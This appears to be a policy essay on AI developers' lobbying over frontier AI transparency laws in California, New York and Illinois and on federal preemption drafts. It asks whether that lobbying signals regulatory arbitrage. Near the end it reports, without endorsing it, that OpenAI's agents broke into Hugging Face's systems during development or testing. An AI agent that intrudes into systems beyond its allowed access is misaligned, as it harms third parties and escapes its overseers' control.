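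Hirschman thought that complaining works better when people can credibly threaten to leave, but that people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. The second point supports the sceptics, because a developer that could escape a transparency law at almost no cost would have little reason to pay lobbyists to weaken it. Lobbying therefore suggests that the developer expects the law to bind it. The inference is loose, because lobbying may just cost less than escaping the law, and trade associations lobby for many companies at once.

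Lobbying is better evidence about arbitrage when a company threatens to leave, because observers can compare the threat with what the company does later. Requests for narrower definitions also matter, because those definitions could let companies avoid the rules by falling outside them. A company can also cite one jurisdiction's lighter rule as a reason to weaken another's. If it succeeds, companies can no longer exploit the difference, but the public in the stricter jurisdiction loses the same protection it would have lost if the company had escaped the rule.

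### What California took out of SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists more than a dozen ways legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

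Some less prominent changes matter more for arbitrage. The bill stopped covering foundation models below the compute threshold, and it dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. If developers now cluster just under 10^26 operations, the legislature has to pass a new law to cover them.

It is hard to trace who asked for each change. The San Francisco Public Press reports that technology lobbyists told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that they disapproved of early versions. But Wiener did not answer the outlet's request for records of contacts with the industry, and officials refused to release them under an exemption for legislators' correspondence.

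After these concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still asked for changes in a joint letter. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, objected to quarterly summaries on internal use and to having to justify redactions, and called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. In the text the committee quotes, they did not ask legislators to drop the duty to publish a safety framework.

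The groups also opposed the revenue test, arguing that a small developer such as DeepSeek could build a dangerous model. Raising the threshold to $500 million therefore went against their stated position. The change was closer to what OpenAI requested in August 2025, when it urged California to spare smaller developers and start-ups, but no public evidence shows that the request caused it.

Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without a law, competition might push laboratories to cut back their disclosures. A developer that already discloses this information gains if the law makes its rivals disclose it too. Anthropic also tried to shape the bill. The San Francisco Public Press, citing state records, reported that it spent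 $200,000 on lobbying over the law, but the records don't include which changes it sought.

### Obeying one law by following another

The request that comes closest to arbitrage is from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that this would prevent duplication, and that federal bodies could run tests that need national security expertise.

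The European route was not obviously less demanding, given the EU's lower compute threshold and larger fines. But Californians would have lost the public documents, since the equivalent documents under the Code go only to the AI Office. The federal route could have been much less demanding, because a company can agree to let a federal agency test its models for dangerous capabilities without promising to publish a framework, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers.

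A blogger writing as nomadsvagabonds called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. That is partly right, because although the letter itself was lobbying, California's agreement would have let each developer choose the regime that suited it best, which would have been arbitrage with the state's permission.

The payments news site PYMNTS reports that OpenAI also lobbied the European Commission to weaken provisions of the Code of Practice, the standard it later offered California as a substitute. It isn't clear how much the Commission conceded. OpenAI says it then became the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the Code. It wrote to Newsom the following week. Meta also disliked the Code and refused to sign it, so under OpenAI's proposal Meta would have needed a federal agreement to get the same exemption in California.

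California adopted a much narrower version of the idea. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal laws or guidance on incident reporting, but only if they are at least as strict as the state's own requirements. A developer can save some paperwork this way but can't switch to a weaker rule.

### From floor to ceiling in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a version that went further than SB 53 in several respects. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with one that was nearly verbatim SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes an anonymous source as saying that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling".

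Hochul signed the original bill on condition that the legislature would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a substantial overhaul, but legislators won back some of what Hochul wanted to remove, as City & State New York (2025) reported. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for incidents and allows larger fines for repeat violations than California's does.

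| | SB 53 before the final amendments | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the heaviest duties | Developers with over $100 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
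| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original RAISE Act also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban, so a developer can release a model that fails its own safety tests as long as it complies with the framework and publishes the results.

Hochul's text also left out a provision on small models distilled from larger ones, which the legislature had included to cover companies like DeepSeek. Aligning the two states' laws removed most of the differences a company could exploit, but it also gave New York the same gap for small, capable models that California has.

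The industry had campaigned hard against the original bill. The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, warned in a letter that it would undermine New York's role as a hub for AI innovation. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, the Alliance also indicated that companies would probably not offer advanced models in New York, which added a threat of exit to the lobbying. Nobody can test whether companies would have withheld their models, because that version of the bill never took effect.

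Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He also said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

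But lobbying may not explain everything New York gave up. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect her decisions. Hochul had also received money from the other side, through a fundraiser held by Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, that raised about $250,000 for her.

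California's SB 53 seems to have helped New York's RAISE Act by making it awkward for Governor Hochul, a Democrat, to reject frontier regulation, but also hurt it by giving her a milder text to copy. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders thought an outright veto unlikely, especially now that California had a law, but worried that Hochul would weaken the bill.

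OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it, according to IAPP. By then they could expect the amended law to add little to what California already required of them.

### The split over audits in Illinois

In Illinois, some of the companies that SB 315 will cover openly disagreed with the trade groups. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill even though it contained the yearly audits that California had dropped. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

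Anthropic also helped shape this bill. The news service CNHI lists the company, the state's emergency management agency, the group Secure AI and Senate Republicans among those whose requests led to amendments in May 2026. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor and postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, argued against the audits on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. She mainly argued that nobody had yet developed standards for such an audit or a way to certify auditors, so developers would face fines of up to $3 million for not meeting a requirement they could not meet. She asked the legislature to remove the audits, or at least to study first whether they were feasible.

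The NYU Stern Center answered that developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit only checks whether a company follows its own framework. These points address most of the objection, though developers with vague frameworks would pass such an audit easily.

Bos also warned that if Illinois imposed expensive requirements while other states did not, frontier AI development would "move to more hospitable jurisdictions". This industry argument is weak here because Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco and so have little development to move out of Illinois. The legislature kept the audits, and neither company has threatened to leave the Illinois market over them.

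A developer may support an audit of itself to show customers that its safety claims are true, or to burden rivals whose frameworks are weaker. It may also back a modest audit now to head off a harsher one later. This support was not an attempt to keep out start-ups, because the audit requirement exempts smaller developers.

The Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. A trade group's partners don't necessarily agree with every letter it sends. But a company can take no public position on a bill and let the group oppose it, so the silence of Google and Amazon is hard to interpret.

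### One federal law for all the states

A federal law could end arbitrage between states by displacing their rules. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported in June on a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models.

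Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the bill does not distinguish federalizing them from preempting them. Large developers would still have to publish safety frameworks, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

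The draft would be stricter than SB 53 in at least one way, because it allows fines of up to $1 million a day. Publishing a safety report three weeks late could then lead to fines of up to $21 million, so a developer that would lose $11.5 million in profit by delaying its model that long would do better to wait.

The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU would keep its own requirement, so the gap between American and European rules on training data would widen while the gaps between US states closed.

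Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. He has a point about timing, since the freeze would last three years and developers' training methods can undermine a compute threshold within one or two. House plans from November would avoid this by keeping state laws that are stronger than the federal rules. Illinois could then keep its audits, and a developer looking for a lighter regime within the United States would still have to meet the federal minimum.

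The Senate proposal was more demanding. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws but also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

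A company has far more reason to avoid a law that can block its product than one that requires a report on it, so sceptics could no longer rely on evidence from the transparency laws if the Senate draft became law. A developer might keep its best model for internal use or release it abroad first to avoid being blocked, but it would gain little by doing either just to avoid a reporting requirement.

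Congress has moved slowly. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described another House bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. SB 53 was still in force in early December.

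### What the industry spent

AI companies' lobbying spending is large compared with the fines that the transparency laws allow. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures from the watchdog Issue One cited in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That total covers all their federal lobbying, including on issues such as taxes and copyright.

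Election spending is even larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the group has more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. Its targets include Bores, who was running for Congress, and it called the RAISE Act part of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs that mostly support industry-friendly candidates in California and oppose AI laws Meta considers burdensome.

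Campaigns aimed at a single bill cost much less. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 on its 2025 campaign against AI regulation in New York. Anthropic spent a comparable amount in California, $200,000.

### What the companies were fighting

This record can be read as evidence against the sceptics. Companies wouldn't spend tens of millions of dollars to fight duties that cost them almost nothing, so on this reading the duties must be more burdensome than the sceptics think, and companies have a stronger motive to avoid them.

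The transparency duties alone would not justify the $65 million Meta spent on politics. If those duties cost Meta an extra $1 million a year, abolishing them would save it $10 million over a decade, less than a sixth of what it spent, even if the spending were certain to succeed. The spending makes more sense as protection against future laws. If a company fears a liability law that would cost it $5 billion, making that law two percentage points less likely is worth $100 million.

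Future rules matter for arbitrage too. A company may oppose a disclosure law that costs little to comply with because it expects legislators to add audits, licences or liability once they have a regulator and a list of covered developers. New York's new office can already write additional reporting requirements. If companies lobby for this reason, their lobbying is weak evidence of whether they would avoid today's law, but good evidence of how they might respond to a stricter one.

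The other reading is that companies mainly oppose liability, audits and conflicting rules, and can tolerate transparency. The amendments to SB 53 fit this reading well, since they kept framework and transparency reports in a simpler form but dropped audits, high fines and early incident reports. OpenAI's support for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm also fits.

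However, NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) objected to the transparency duty itself. It argued that making a company describe how it reduces the risk of critical harm is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. A court that accepted this argument could strike down the framework requirement in all three states. Some companies also objected to particular disclosures, such as quarterly summaries in California. Opposition to audits was not universal either, since Anthropic and OpenAI supported them in Illinois.

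The companies' records differ too much for either reading to cover them all.

| Company | Support for binding rules | Opposition, or attempts to soften rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53 before it passed; RAISE as signed; SB 315 | Requested some of the amendments to SB 315; prefers federal law to differing state laws |
| OpenAI | RAISE as signed; SB 315; a stronger SB 53 and mandatory federal rules in 2026 | Sought substitute compliance in California in 2025; lobbied to soften the EU Code; backed limits on liability |
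| Alphabet | Signed the EU Code | Its Google is a partner of the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 and SB 315 |
| Meta | None known among these bills | Refused to sign the EU Code; belongs to the AI Alliance, which opposed RAISE; funded super PACs |

Anthropic's record is the most consistent and fits the sceptical argument best, while Meta's fits it worst. Meta also withheld the most models from Europe. One company is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a developer that gives its models away can more credibly threaten to leave a market when it lobbies.

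OpenAI's position has changed the most. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called in September for mandatory national safety requirements and stated that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That description is generous, because OpenAI was not among the bill's registered supporters a year earlier and had asked Newsom to let developers comply by other means. Lehane also acknowledges that OpenAI now backs some Californian bills it had previously declined to endorse, and attributes this to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

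The company still wants states to copy one another. In July, Lehane (2026) called this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, meaning that matching state laws create a national standard for Congress to adopt. He named frameworks, incident reports and audits as the essential elements, and warned that further additions risked "policy creep". A lower compute threshold or tougher reporting rules in one state would presumably count as such creep, so the strategy limits both arbitrage between states and how strict any one state can be. In September, Lehane added that harmonisation should not freeze the requirements.

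OpenAI made its most specific request in August 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the request "a surprising 180". Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, so that developers would notice serious incidents such as break-ins. OpenAI also wants developers to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing.

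Both duties would go beyond current law. OpenAI had strong reasons to look responsible that month, but the notification duty would have applied to its own conduct in July, when it was slow to admit its part in the hack. A company that only wanted to minimize its disclosure burden would be unlikely to choose that example.
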